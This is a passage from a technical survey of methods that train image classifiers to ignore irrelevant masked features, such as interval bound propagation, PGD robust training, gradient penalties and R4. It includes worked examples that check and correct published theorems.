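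Depth can make the errors grow exponentially. Suppose a layer turns the pair $(a, b)$ into $\big((a+b)/\sqrt{2},\ (a-b)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. This preserves the length of the pair, and applying it twice returns the original values. If $a$ and $b$ start in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic widens both intervals by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each layer, because it replaces a tilted square with an upright box large enough to contain it. After ten such layers, the values are back where they started, but the calculated intervals are $[-32, 32]$. This is called the wrapping effect. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that researchers have attributed the looseness of IBP on trained networks to it.

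Training on the bounds counteracts some of this growth, because weights that keep the intervals narrow can lower the loss. With enough layers, however, restricting the weights this way makes the task hard to learn. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks of fewer than four layers, although their own networks for skin and leaf photographs had seven. Neither they nor Ghitu and colleagues report IBP-Ex results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. Ghitu and colleagues say that interval bounds on large architectures become too wide to rule anything out.

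### Choosing the radius

Work on adversarial examples uses small radii, often 8/255 (eight of the 255 steps between black and white), because a large change to a whole image could turn it into a picture of something else. Changes limited to a mask of irrelevant pixels don't need such a small radius. For example, no change to a masked patch in a skin image can make a benign lesion malignant. Ghitu and colleagues therefore argue that the model should be insensitive to moderate or large changes in the masked features.

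If the nuisance can take any value, the radius should cover its whole range. For pixel values from 0 to 1, that means a radius of 1, about 32 times the common choice. A smaller radius can miss most of the shortcut's effect, as a radius of 0.1 does in the patch example. In Heo and colleagues' tests on their version of Decoy MNIST, PGD-Ex averaged 19% accuracy with a radius of 0.1 and between 68% and 75% with radii from 2 to 4. Accuracy fell to 57% with a radius of 5, possibly because a larger region is harder to search.

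A large radius is more of a problem for IBP, because the intervals in the first layer widen in proportion to both the radius and the number of features that can move. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a radius of 8/255 on the whole image allows a total movement of about 96. A nuisance of 6 by 6 colour pixels has 108 values, so a radius of 1 allows a total movement of 108. If the weights are of similar size, the nuisance therefore widens the intervals slightly more than the attack on the whole image does.

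The network can avoid this by shrinking the weights on the nuisance, which is easy if the nuisance is always in the same place and the first layer has separate weights for each pixel. A convolutional layer applies the same weights everywhere, so it cannot shrink them for the patch without also shrinking them for the lesion. Later layers then have to separate the two, after the intervals have widened.

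Heo and colleagues usually chose the largest radius, from a range of 0.01 to 2, at which IBP training still converged. Convergence therefore limited the radius, which may be smaller than the amount the irrelevant inputs vary in use.

### Steps and schedules

PGD also requires choosing a number of steps, each of which adds a forward and backward pass. Heo and colleagues used seven and saw little gain from using more. With 25 steps, worst-group accuracy on skin photographs became unstable, while on leaf photographs the number of steps made little difference.

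IBP needs no steps, but its radius has to be increased on a schedule. The weights are random at first, and a full-sized radius produces very wide intervals, so the loss gives little useful guidance. Training therefore usually starts with a radius of zero, which makes the IBP loss equal to the ordinary loss, and increases it gradually. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that the original method needed hundreds of passes through the training data for this increase. Later researchers shortened the process by using initial weights that keep the growth of the intervals steady from layer to layer.

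Many schedules also shift the weight from the ordinary loss to the certified loss as the radius grows. Later work dropped this shift as unnecessary, but Kaulen and colleagues found it crucial for combining high accuracy with strong guarantees. Heo and colleagues instead increased the radius linearly while lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5.

### Adding the gradient penalty

Robust training and the gradient penalty can go into the same loss. Heo and colleagues simply add them:

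$$\sum_i \Big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{robust}}(x_i, y_i, m_i) + \lambda\, \big\| m_i \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x_i) \big\|^2 \Big] + \frac{\beta}{2} \|\theta\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell_{\text{robust}}$ is the loss at the point PGD finds, or on the worst-case logits from IBP. The last term is weight decay, which they tune separately.

The two methods have different weaknesses. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty seems to have suppressed the core gradient too, while IBP-Ex left a considerable nuisance gradient, which Heo and colleagues attribute to the large number of nuisance features. When the two are combined, the penalty reduces the remaining gradient at each example, and the robust loss extends the insensitivity to nearby inputs. Heo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 when combining the penalty with IBP and found the results fairly stable. The combination outperformed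 either method alone in most of their tests.

Heo and colleagues also measured how long each method took on skin photographs, relative to ordinary training:

| Training method | Relative running time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| IBP | 2.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 2.3 |
| IBP plus gradient penalty | 3.5 |
| PGD | 4.9 |
| PGD plus gradient penalty | 7.0 |

IBP takes little computation because bounding a layer requires only two extra calculations, one for the centres of the intervals and one for their half-widths. Using IBP and the penalty together has an overhead about equal to their separate overheads combined (1.2 and 1.3). Heo and colleagues describe IBP as ten times faster than PGD, but the running times they report differ by a factor of only 2.2. They also found that IBP needed about 40% as much memory as PGD.

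### Certified training after IBP

Some methods give tighter bounds than IBP, such as linear relaxations, which enclose each ReLU between two straight lines and so keep track of how values depend on the input. But training with them usually produces worse models than training with IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the usual explanation, that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

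The more successful approach has been to mix IBP with PGD. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss, which overestimates the worst-case loss, and the PGD loss, which underestimates it. SABR uses PGD to find a harmful point, then calculates intervals for a small box around it instead of for the whole region. Neither method's loss is a guaranteed upper bound, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one. De Palma allowed it up to 600 seconds per image.

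Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, while AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities. The table compares AD-CERT with IBP on seven-layer networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proves that no change within the radius causes a wrong answer. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

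| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary accuracy | IBP, certified accuracy | AD-CERT, ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% | 19.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached an ordinary accuracy of 28.6% and a certified accuracy of 14.1% at a radius of 1/255. Compared with IBP, it raised certified accuracy by more than eight points at the two smallest radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it barely raised certified accuracy, though ordinary accuracy still gained about five points. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods with 300 trials for each benchmark and also found only marginal progress at the larger radius since the introduction of IBP. They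 showed that the common practice of tuning on the test set had inflated earlier results. The limited progress at large radii is discouraging for masks, which require them, though a mask also restricts the change to fewer features.

A network can be robust even when nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. De Palma's PGD-trained teacher for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 classified 78.2% of the unchanged test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 41.6%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 images.

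Another approach to certification scales to very large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The network's output can therefore change by no more than its input, measured by straight-line distance, so loose intervals don't accumulate. But the guarantees cover only small changes, with a length of around 1. If all 7,500 colour values of a patch move by 0.1, the change has a length of 8.7. The limit also applies equally in every direction, so, like weight decay, it restricts sensitivity to the lesion too.

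## What theory says about moving away from the training points

For very small changes to the nuisance, the gradient penalty and worst-case training do almost the same thing. They diverge as the changes grow, and how soon they diverge depends mainly on how fast the gradient changes as the input moves away from the training examples.

### Where the two methods agree

The earlier first-order formula for the worst change in a model's output also applies to its loss. With a mask and a limit $\kappa$ on each feature, it becomes

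$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \kappa} \ell(x + \delta \odot m) \approx \ell(x) + \kappa \sum_j m_j \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right|.$$

Substituting this into the masked objective of Heo and colleagues gives $(1+\alpha)$ times the ordinary loss, plus $\alpha\kappa$ times the sum of the absolute nuisance derivatives. So for a small radius, robust training is ordinary training with a gradient penalty whose strength grows with the radius. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a corresponding result for attacks that can change the whole input. To first order, training on an equal mix of original and attacked examples adds half the radius times the dual norm of the gradient to the ordinary loss.

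If the score is linear, $f = w \cdot x + b$, the worst change moves it by exactly $\kappa \sum_j m_j |w_j|$, however large the radius. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this to remove the search from worst-case training. Without a mask, the worst squared error on an example is

$$\big(|y - w \cdot x| + \kappa \|w\|_*\big)^2,$$

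because the most harmful change pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong.

A classification loss is nonlinear in the input even when the score is linear. For the logistic classifier from earlier, at the input $(1, 1)$, the worst nuisance change of size 0.1 raises the loss by about as much as the first-order estimate. The worst change of size 1 lowers the logit by exactly 2 but raises the loss by 0.265, nearly three times the estimate of 0.095. This gap is harmless for a linear score, because one can compute the worst logit exactly and then compute the loss from it.

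The equivalence involves the gradient's norm, whereas Ross and colleagues penalise its square. Finlay and Oberman derive the square by replacing the fixed radius with a cost: a change $v$ of any size is allowed, but the search for the worst one subtracts $\|v\|^2/2\rho$ from the loss it achieves. If the curvature of the loss is at most $h$, then

$$\max_v \left[\ell(x+v) - \frac{\|v\|^2}{2\rho}\right] \le \ell(x) + \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho h)}\, \|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*^2 ,$$

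provided that $\rho h < 1$. The squared penalty then limits the damage from changes that are cheap enough to matter. Once $\rho$ reaches $1/h$, curvature can raise the loss as fast as the cost rises, and no multiple of the gradient bounds the damage. The condition is easy to overlook in practice because training uses a single penalty strength, into which both $\rho$ and $h$ disappear.

### Margin, gradient and first-order error

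Finlay and Oberman also ask how far an input must move before the model's answer changes. Let the margin $M(x)$ be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the answer is right while $M$ is positive. If the margin never changes faster than $L$ per unit of distance, a harmful change $v$ must satisfy

$$\|v\| \ge \frac{M(x)}{L}.$$

This bound can be very loose, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space and most examples may be nowhere near it. A second bound uses the gradient at the example itself. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest amount by which the margin can fall below its straight-line prediction during a move of length up to $\varepsilon$, starting from any input. No change of that length can alter a right answer if

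$$M(x) - \omega(\varepsilon) \ge \varepsilon\, \|\nabla M(x)\|_* .$$

Finlay and Oberman conclude from this that a model is robust if it has a large margin, a small gradient and a small first-order error $\omega$. The error $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is at most $\tfrac12 h\varepsilon^2$ when the curvature is at most $h$. The same argument works with a mask if $v$ changes only the nuisance features and the gradient includes only those features.

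The ordinary classification loss encourages a large margin, and the gradient penalty encourages a small gradient. The exact penalty does not constrain $\omega$, although the finite-difference version does over its short step. Robust training acts on the margin, the gradient and $\omega$ together, because the loss at the changed input is low only if the margin remains after the move.

The margin condition also explains why shrinking every gradient doesn't help. In the two-layer logistic classifier from earlier, with logit $v(x_1 + 2x_2)$, halving $v$ reduces the penalty but also halves the margin at $(1,1)$ from 3 to 1.5. The answer still changes when the nuisance moves by 1.5. Finlay and Oberman use the same reasoning to explain one kind of gradient masking, in which small gradients make a model look robust when it isn't.

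$L$ and $\omega$ can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimate both by recording the largest values in batches of data and fitting an extreme value distribution to them. They report that the resulting radii, which are heuristic, fail on some test images.

### A function that is flat at every training point

The third condition can fail completely while the gradient penalty is zero. Suppose the margin depends on a single nuisance $z$ through

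$$M(z) = 1 - f(z), \qquad f(z) = 1 - \cos(2\pi z),$$

and every training example has a whole number for $z$. At each of these points $f$ is 0, the margin is 1, and the derivative $2\pi\sin(2\pi z)$ is zero. Halfway between two training points $f$ is 2, so the margin is −1 and the answer is wrong. The classification loss and the gradient penalty would be the same if $f$ were zero everywhere. More training examples at whole numbers would not help, but a single one at $z = 0.5$ would expose the problem.

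How much do the bounds guarantee here? The steepest slope is $2\pi$, so the first bound guarantees a radius of $1/2\pi$, or about 0.159. The curvature is at most $4\pi^2$, or about 39.5. With a zero gradient and a margin of 1, the second bound requires

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 4\pi^2 \varepsilon^2 \le 1,$$

which gives a radius of about 0.225. The true limit is 0.25, where the cosine reaches zero. The curvature bound is therefore nearly tight, but it covers less than half the distance to the worst point.

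With a zero gradient and a margin of 1, the guaranteed radius is $\sqrt{2/h}$, so doubling it requires reducing the curvature $h$ to a quarter of its value. To guarantee a radius of 1, the curvature must fall to 2, about a twentieth of its value in this example. This is why the gradient penalty tends to need strong weight decay when the nuisance can change a lot.

Robust training handles this function much more easily. PGD starts at a random point within a radius of 0.5 and reaches the worst point, because $f$ rises all the way there. The training loss then includes the wrong answer at $z = 0.5$.

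The cosine example illustrates a general result. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be concluded about a model's outputs elsewhere from its output and gradient at one point. It calls the gradient informative if, on a random sample of other points, the gradient rules out some pattern of outputs that the output alone would allow. The gradient rules out nothing for the class of all differentiable functions, for functions whose gradient has a fixed upper limit everywhere, or for polynomials of unlimited degree. It becomes informative when there is also a limit on how fast it can change, or when the polynomials have bounded degree and coefficients.

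The proof works by altering a function in a tiny neighbourhood of the point, which gives it any desired gradient there without changing its values on the sample. Günther and colleagues show that the negative result still holds for any finite number of points. One could therefore take a network that relies fully on a shortcut, flatten it in a tiny region around each training example, and bring the gradient penalty to zero while leaving nearly all its other predictions unchanged. The result does not mean training will find such a function. Günther and colleagues consider what a gradient rules out with certainty and leave high-probability versions to future work. Networks trained with the penalty did ignore large changes of shade in the original Decoy MNIST, so some tendency toward smoother functions must have helped.

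### A shortcut behind an inactive unit

In a ReLU network, the slope can appear suddenly. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

at the training example $(1, 0)$, where $x_2$ is the nuisance and a positive score is right. The score is 1. The ReLU outputs zero until $x_2$ exceeds 0.5, so the derivative with respect to the nuisance is zero. As $x_2$ increases further the score falls steeply, passing zero at $x_2 = 0.75$ and reaching −1 at $x_2 = 1$. With a radius of 1, $x_2$ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1.

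| Method | What it finds at $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | A penalty of 0 |
| PGD starting at the example | No slope to follow, so a worst score of 1 |
| PGD with a uniform random start | A worst score of −1 one time in four, otherwise no slope |
| IBP | Scores in $[-1, 1]$ |
| Exact range | Scores in $[-1, 1]$ |

The random start succeeds only if it lands between 0.5 and 1, a quarter of the allowed range. Training repeats the search on every pass through the data, and the chance that ten searches all miss is about 6%. If training instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, without a search, only about 5% of draws move the nuisance past 0.5.

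IBP bounds the score without relying on chance. The input to the ReLU lies in $[-1.5, 0.5]$, its output in $[0, 0.5]$, and the score in $[1 - 2, 1]$. The interval is exact here because the nuisance passes through a single unit, so interval arithmetic loses no dependencies. Training on the lower limit gives the model a signal to reduce the weight of 4 and another to raise the threshold of 0.5 so that the unit stays inactive, while the gradient penalty gives neither signal.

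Finlay and Oberman warn of this behaviour, in which a ReLU network's loss may rise rapidly after a very small change to the input even where its gradient is small. Ordinary curvature is of little use here because it is zero on each flat piece and undefined at a kink. Their error $\omega$ still works but can be pessimistic. It covers moves from any input, including one just below the kink, so the nuisance version of their second bound guarantees a radius of only 0.25 in this example. If $\omega$ covered only moves from $(1, 0)$, the bound would give the true distance of 0.75.

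### Two theorems about Gaussian processes

Heo and colleagues try to turn the contrast into general theorems. They analyse Gaussian-process regression, which starts from a probability distribution over functions and updates it on the training data. Their model has a core input $x_1$ and a nuisance $x_2$. It assumes that the function's values at two inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ are correlated by

$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_1 - \tilde x_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2} - \frac{(x_2 - \tilde x_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\right).$$

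The length scales $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set how far an input must move before the function's value can change much, so a large length scale means a smooth function. Heo and colleagues give each $\theta_i^{-2}$ a Gamma distribution with shape $a$ and rate $b$. The mean of this distribution is $a/b$, so a small $a/b$ favors large length scales and therefore strong smoothing.

Theorem 1 concerns the gradient penalty. The model treats "the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero" as an extra observation at every training example, which corresponds to a penalty that has reached zero. The theorem says that the fitted function satisfies

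$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \ge \frac{2\delta a}{b}\, \Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2 x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to". Heo and colleagues conclude that the only way to keep the change small is to make $a/b$ very small. In principle one could smooth the function along $x_2$ alone, but they point out that in a neural network one can usually impose only overall smoothness.

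Theorem 2 concerns robust training. It calls an input covered if the model's loss there is below a small threshold. The coverage $C$, which is small when training has worked well, is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input in the domain to the nearest covered one. The theorem states that

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2C\,\frac{a}{b}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value and the proof takes $\delta_{\max}$ to be the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to the nearest training example. If robust training makes $C$ small, the argument goes, the function changes little without strong smoothing.

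A fit small enough to solve by hand lets us check both. Suppose there are two training examples, $(0, 0)$ with target −1 and $(1, 1)$ with target 1, so that the core (first coordinate) and the nuisance (second coordinate) predict the target equally well. The test input $(1, 0)$ has the core of the second example and the nuisance of the first, and a model that ignores the nuisance would give it the value 1. Both length scales equal a fixed $\theta$. An ordinary fit gives the test input exactly 0 for any $\theta$, because the test input is equally far from both examples. The table adds two other fits. One also requires the nuisance derivative to be zero at both examples. The other imitates successful robust training by adding $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ with the right targets, and its column gives the value at $(1, 0.5)$, midway between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The right value is 1 for all three fits.

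| Length scale $\theta$ | Ordinary fit at $(1, 0)$ | Zero derivative, at $(1, 0)$ | Both nuisance values covered, at $(1, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

The general claim behind Theorem 1 holds up well. Zero derivatives at the training examples barely reduce the shortcut when the length scale is half the distance between the examples, but nearly remove it when the length scale is three times that distance. The ordinary fit shows that smoothing alone does not have this effect. Heo and colleagues found the same pattern in a small network fitted to two-dimensional data.

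The printed bound, however, cannot be right. It grows with the sixth power of $x_2$, while the fitted function is a weighted sum of terms that fade to zero far from the data. In the two-example fit, the output approaches 0 as $x_2$ moves far away, which is exactly 1 below its value at the second example. Heo and colleagues' own formula for the fit, in the appendix to their paper, also fades to zero. Reversing the sign of every target would also reverse the sign of every change in the fitted function, but the right-hand side of the bound would stay the same because it contains no targets.

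The error seems to come from the last steps of the proof. They replace each fading factor with a linear lower bound, which falls toward minus infinity as distance grows, and then multiply the bounds together. Multiplying inequalities this way is valid only when the signs of the terms are known, and here they are not. An earlier step also assumes that the move $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to every training example, which excludes the most interesting case, a large move starting at a training example.

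Theorem 2 is also qualitatively right. Better coverage reduces the need for smoothing but doesn't remove it. With both nuisance values covered, the fit is within about 10% of the right value at a length scale of 0.5, where the zero-derivative fit fails completely. But the bound still needs the smoothness factor $a/b$, because when the length scale is only a quarter of the gap between covered points, the output falls to 0.27 midway between them (first row of the table).

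The exact form of this bound also fails. Its proof starts from the ordinary Gaussian-process fit, and robust training enters only through the value of $C$, so the bound should apply to the ordinary fit in the table. On the unit square, with a length scale of 2, $C$ is at most 0.5, $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.5, $f_{\max}$ is 1, and $1/\theta^2$, which takes the place of $a/b$, is 0.25. The bound is then at most 0.125, but the output changes by 1 between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

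Two steps in the proof allow this. First, the proof bounds the slope as if every training example contributed to the function with the same sign. Here one example contributes positively and the other negatively, so their contributions cancel in the function's value but add up in its slope. Second, the definition of coverage measures distance only along $x_2$, so $(0, 0)$ counts as covering the nuisance value 0 for an input whose core is 1, although the two inputs have different targets.

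A simpler statement avoids both problems. Suppose the core input is fixed and the output never changes by more than $s$ per unit of nuisance. If every nuisance value lies within $C$ of one at which the output is within $\tau$ of the right value, then the output is always within $sC + \tau$ of the right value, and any two nuisance values give outputs within $2(sC + \tau)$ of each other. This holds for any model, including a neural network, however it was trained. Robust training would then help by making $C$ smaller than a penalty at the training points does.

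Whether it does so has to be measured, and Heo and colleagues never measure $C$ in their experiments. Low loss on the training examples and their changed versions would not be enough to show it, since $C$ also covers core inputs that training never saw. The optimisation may also fail. A Gaussian-process fit has the same form as a kernel machine, a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe worst-case training of these models as a challenging non-convex problem and solve only an approximation, which is convex for two classes but not for more. So the low value of $C$ on which Theorem 2 depends is not guaranteed even for the kind of model the theorem describes. Yadav and colleagues also found that ordinarily trained kernel machines lose accuracy more gradually under attack than ordinarily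 trained neural networks do, so results for one may not hold for the other.

### The proposition about ReLU networks

To show that the argument extends to neural networks, Heo and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Their Proposition 2 assumes that the nuisance gradient is zero at every training example. If the nuisance then moves by $\Delta x$ from one of them, the proposition says that the output changes by

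$$|f(x + \Delta x) - f(x)| = \Theta\big((\|\beta\|^2 + \|w\|^2)\,\|\Delta x\|\big).$$

Taken literally, this means that the change lies between two fixed multiples of the right-hand side. The lower bound would mean that a network trained with the gradient penalty must be sensitive to large nuisance changes unless its weights are small.

The derivation doesn't establish this. It sorts the hidden units by whether they are active before and after the move, and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which yields only an upper bound. A network whose weights on the nuisance are all zero is a counterexample to the lower bound: its output never changes, however large its other weights are. The upper bound is true but has little to do with the penalty. A ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so

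$$|f(x+\Delta x) - f(x)| \le \|\beta\|\,\|w\|\,\|\Delta x\|$$

for every network of this form, with or without a zero gradient. For the network in the inactive-unit example, written as three ReLUs, this limit is 7.3 for a move of length 1, and the actual change is 2.

If the nuisance gradient is zero at a training example, changing the nuisance inputs affects the output only once some unit switches on or off. The penalty has no direct influence on the weights of a unit that is inactive at every training example, because such a unit adds nothing to the gradient there. Weight decay does reduce those weights, which may be the simplest explanation of why the penalty depends so much on weight decay.

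### Many nuisance features

Theorems 1 and 2 favour robust training, but Heo and colleagues also argue that it has a weakness when there are many nuisance features. Their Proposition 1 considers a linear regression with $D$ nuisance features, each an exact copy of the target $y$, and one core feature equal to $y$ plus random noise of variance $1/K$. The shortcut is thus more accurate than the core. Training uses Avg-Ex with a noise variance of 1. The fitted weights are

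$$w_{\text{nuisance}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \ \text{ for each feature}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 10$, the core weight falls quickly as $D$ grows:

| Nuisance features $D$ | Core weight | Total nuisance weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 392 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

The last row corresponds to half of a 28 by 28 MNIST image. The decline occurs because noise averages out. One noisy copy of $y$ has an error variance of 1, ten times that of the core feature, but the mean of 392 copies has an error variance of only 1/392. The model can therefore recover the shortcut by spreading its weight over all the copies. Heo and colleagues omit the loss on the unchanged examples from this calculation. Including it with equal weight would replace $K$ with $K/2$ and make the decline steeper.

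They present the result as a curse of dimensionality for robust training in general, but it covers only random noise. Expanding the average squared error for a linear model shows what the noise does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(y - w \cdot (x + \epsilon \odot m)\big)^2 = (y - w \cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_j m_j w_j^2 .$$

The added term is exactly the masked gradient penalty with strength $\sigma^2$. If a total weight of 1 is spread evenly over $D$ nuisance features, the term equals $\sigma^2/D$, so the penalty for using the shortcut approaches zero as $D$ grows. The gradient penalty therefore has the same weakness in this model, and Proposition 1 cannot explain why adding it to robust training would help. To keep the core weight at 0.91 with 392 nuisance features, the penalty strength would have to rise from 1 to 392.

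Under a per-feature limit, however, spreading a fixed total weight over more nuisance features does not reduce the exact worst-case error. The formula of Ribeiro and colleagues, restricted to the nuisance, adds $\kappa\sum_j m_j|w_j|$ to the absolute error before squaring. If the weights on the nuisance features are positive and sum to 1, this amount is $\kappa$, whether there is one feature or 392, because the worst change pushes every feature in the harmful direction and nothing averages out. If the limit applied instead to the straight-line length of the whole change, spreading the weight evenly over $D$ features would reduce the added amount to $\kappa/\sqrt{D}$.

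One can solve for the best weights in Heo and colleagues' task with this exact worst case. Suppose $y$ varies widely, so that the weights must sum to 1, and let $s$ be the total nuisance weight. The core feature's noise $e$ then contributes an error of $(1-s)|e|$, and the average worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big((1-s)|e| + \kappa s\big)^2 = \frac{(1-s)^2}{K} + 2\kappa s(1-s)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi K}} + \kappa^2 s^2 ,$$

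if the noise is normally distributed. The number of nuisance features does not appear. With $K = 10$ and a radius of 1, the minimum is at $s = 0$, so the model puts all its weight on the core feature. This remains true if the objective includes the loss on unchanged examples with equal weight.

Ghitu and colleagues argue that IBP-Ex also becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. For a linear regression with $k$ irrelevant features, they show that if no allowed change moves the output by more than $\tau$, the vector of nuisance weights has length at most $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\kappa$. But their proof changes only one feature at a time. Changing all the features at once, each in the direction that pushes the output the same way, shows that the absolute weights sum to at most $\tau/\kappa$. A vector's length never exceeds this sum, so the length is also at most $\tau/\kappa$,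 without the factor $\sqrt{k}$. This tighter limit applies to IBP-Ex because interval arithmetic is exact for a single linear layer.

If a large number of nuisance features does weaken PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex, the cause must therefore lie in nonlinear networks, where PGD may miss the worst change and IBP's intervals become loose. The number of features could matter through the radius. In the regression above, without the loss on unchanged examples, the model puts all its weight on the core when the radius exceeds about 0.40 and all of it on the nuisance when the radius is below about 0.25. The number of features doesn't directly affect these thresholds, but it does affect the width of IBP's intervals, and so the largest radius at which training still converges.

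## Controlling the gradient over a whole region

A gradient penalty limits the nuisance gradient at each training example, while robust training limits the harm from nuisance changes within a radius. Ghitu and colleagues combine the two in R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), which limits the nuisance gradient everywhere within the radius.

### The largest gradient within a radius

In the notation used so far, the R4 loss is

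$$\sum_i \Big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \kappa} \big\| m_i \odot \nabla_x f_\theta(x_i + m_i \odot \xi) \big\| \Big].$$

The change $\xi$ alters only the masked features, and the maximum is the size of the largest nuisance gradient it can reach. In the earlier example of a shortcut behind an inactive unit, $f = x_1 - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$, the nuisance gradient is zero at the training example $(1, 0)$ but has size 4 wherever $x_2$ exceeds 0.5. The ordinary gradient penalty is therefore 0, while the R4 penalty with a radius of 1 is 4.

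Ross and colleagues squared the gradient in their penalty, and R4 does not. A squared penalty pushes less as the gradient shrinks, while an unsquared one keeps pushing equally hard, so R4 can push harder on small gradients.

Finding the maximum exactly is NP-complete even for fully connected networks, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 draws random changes to the masked features, computes the gradient at each, and keeps the largest. Adv-R4 uses projected gradient descent to search for the point with the largest gradient. Each step has to differentiate a gradient, which PGD-Ex never does. Both methods can underestimate the maximum, whereas Cert-R4 computes an upper bound from intervals.

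For text, Rand-R4 replaces suspicious words with others from a fixed list. Adv-R4 goes through the suspicious words one at a time and chooses the replacement that gives the largest gradient. Ghitu and colleagues report no certified version for text.

### Intervals through the backward pass

Cert-R4 relies on a method from Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*. They noticed that the backward pass, which computes the input gradient, consists of the same kinds of operation as the forward pass, so intervals can travel through it too:

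1. Run interval bound propagation forward, and record the interval for the input of every hidden unit.
2. Turn each of these into an interval for the unit's derivative. For a ReLU this is exactly 1 if the input is always positive, exactly 0 if it is always negative, and $[0, 1]$ if it can be either.
3. Work back from the output. At each layer, multiply the gradient interval by the weights and then by the derivative intervals, taking the smallest and largest products of the endpoints.
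4. At the input, keep the intervals for the masked features.

We can bound the gradient over the whole region for the small network from the section on robust training. The true class leads by $\text{ReLU}(c + n) - \text{ReLU}(2n - c)$, with $c = 2$ and $n$ anywhere from 0 to 2. The first unit's input lies in $[2, 4]$, so its derivative is 1. The second unit's input lies in $[-2, 2]$, so its derivative lies in $[0, 1]$. The derivative of the lead with respect to $n$ is therefore in $1 - 2 \cdot [0, 1] = [-1, 1]$. At the training example, where $n = 1$, the lead is 3. Since $n$ can move by at most 1, the lead can't fall below 2, so the loss is at most 0.127. This is the exact worst case, whereas IBP on the outputs gave 0.693. The slope bound is tighter because it accounts for both logits depending on the same value of $n$, which IBP did not do.

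Like forward intervals, these bounds loosen with depth, in this case because each unit that could be either on or off adds uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues put the compute at about four forward passes and used the method on convolutional networks with over half a million parameters. They could not scale it to large architectures, and it does not handle pooling or batch normalisation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) uses the same backward pass with tighter forward bounds, based on linear relaxations, so fewer units could be either on or off.

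ReLUs cause another difficulty during training. In the inactive-unit example, the nuisance gradient lies in $-4 \cdot [0, 1] = [-4, 0]$. Training can narrow this interval by reducing the weight of 4. Raising the threshold slightly above 0.5 doesn't narrow it, because the unit can still switch on and its derivative interval stays at $[0, 1]$. IBP on the output encourages both changes.

### The change in the gradient or its size

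The algorithms that Ghitu and colleagues print for images do not compute the objective above. Rand-R4 keeps the largest value of

$$\|\nabla_x f(x) - \nabla_x f(x')\|,$$

where $x'$ is a changed copy of the example. Adv-R4 searches for a large value of the same difference, and Cert-R4 bounds it. This measures how much the gradient changes, not how large it is. It is unlikely to be a misprint, since Ghitu and colleagues also write in the text that they penalise the maximum change in the input gradients.

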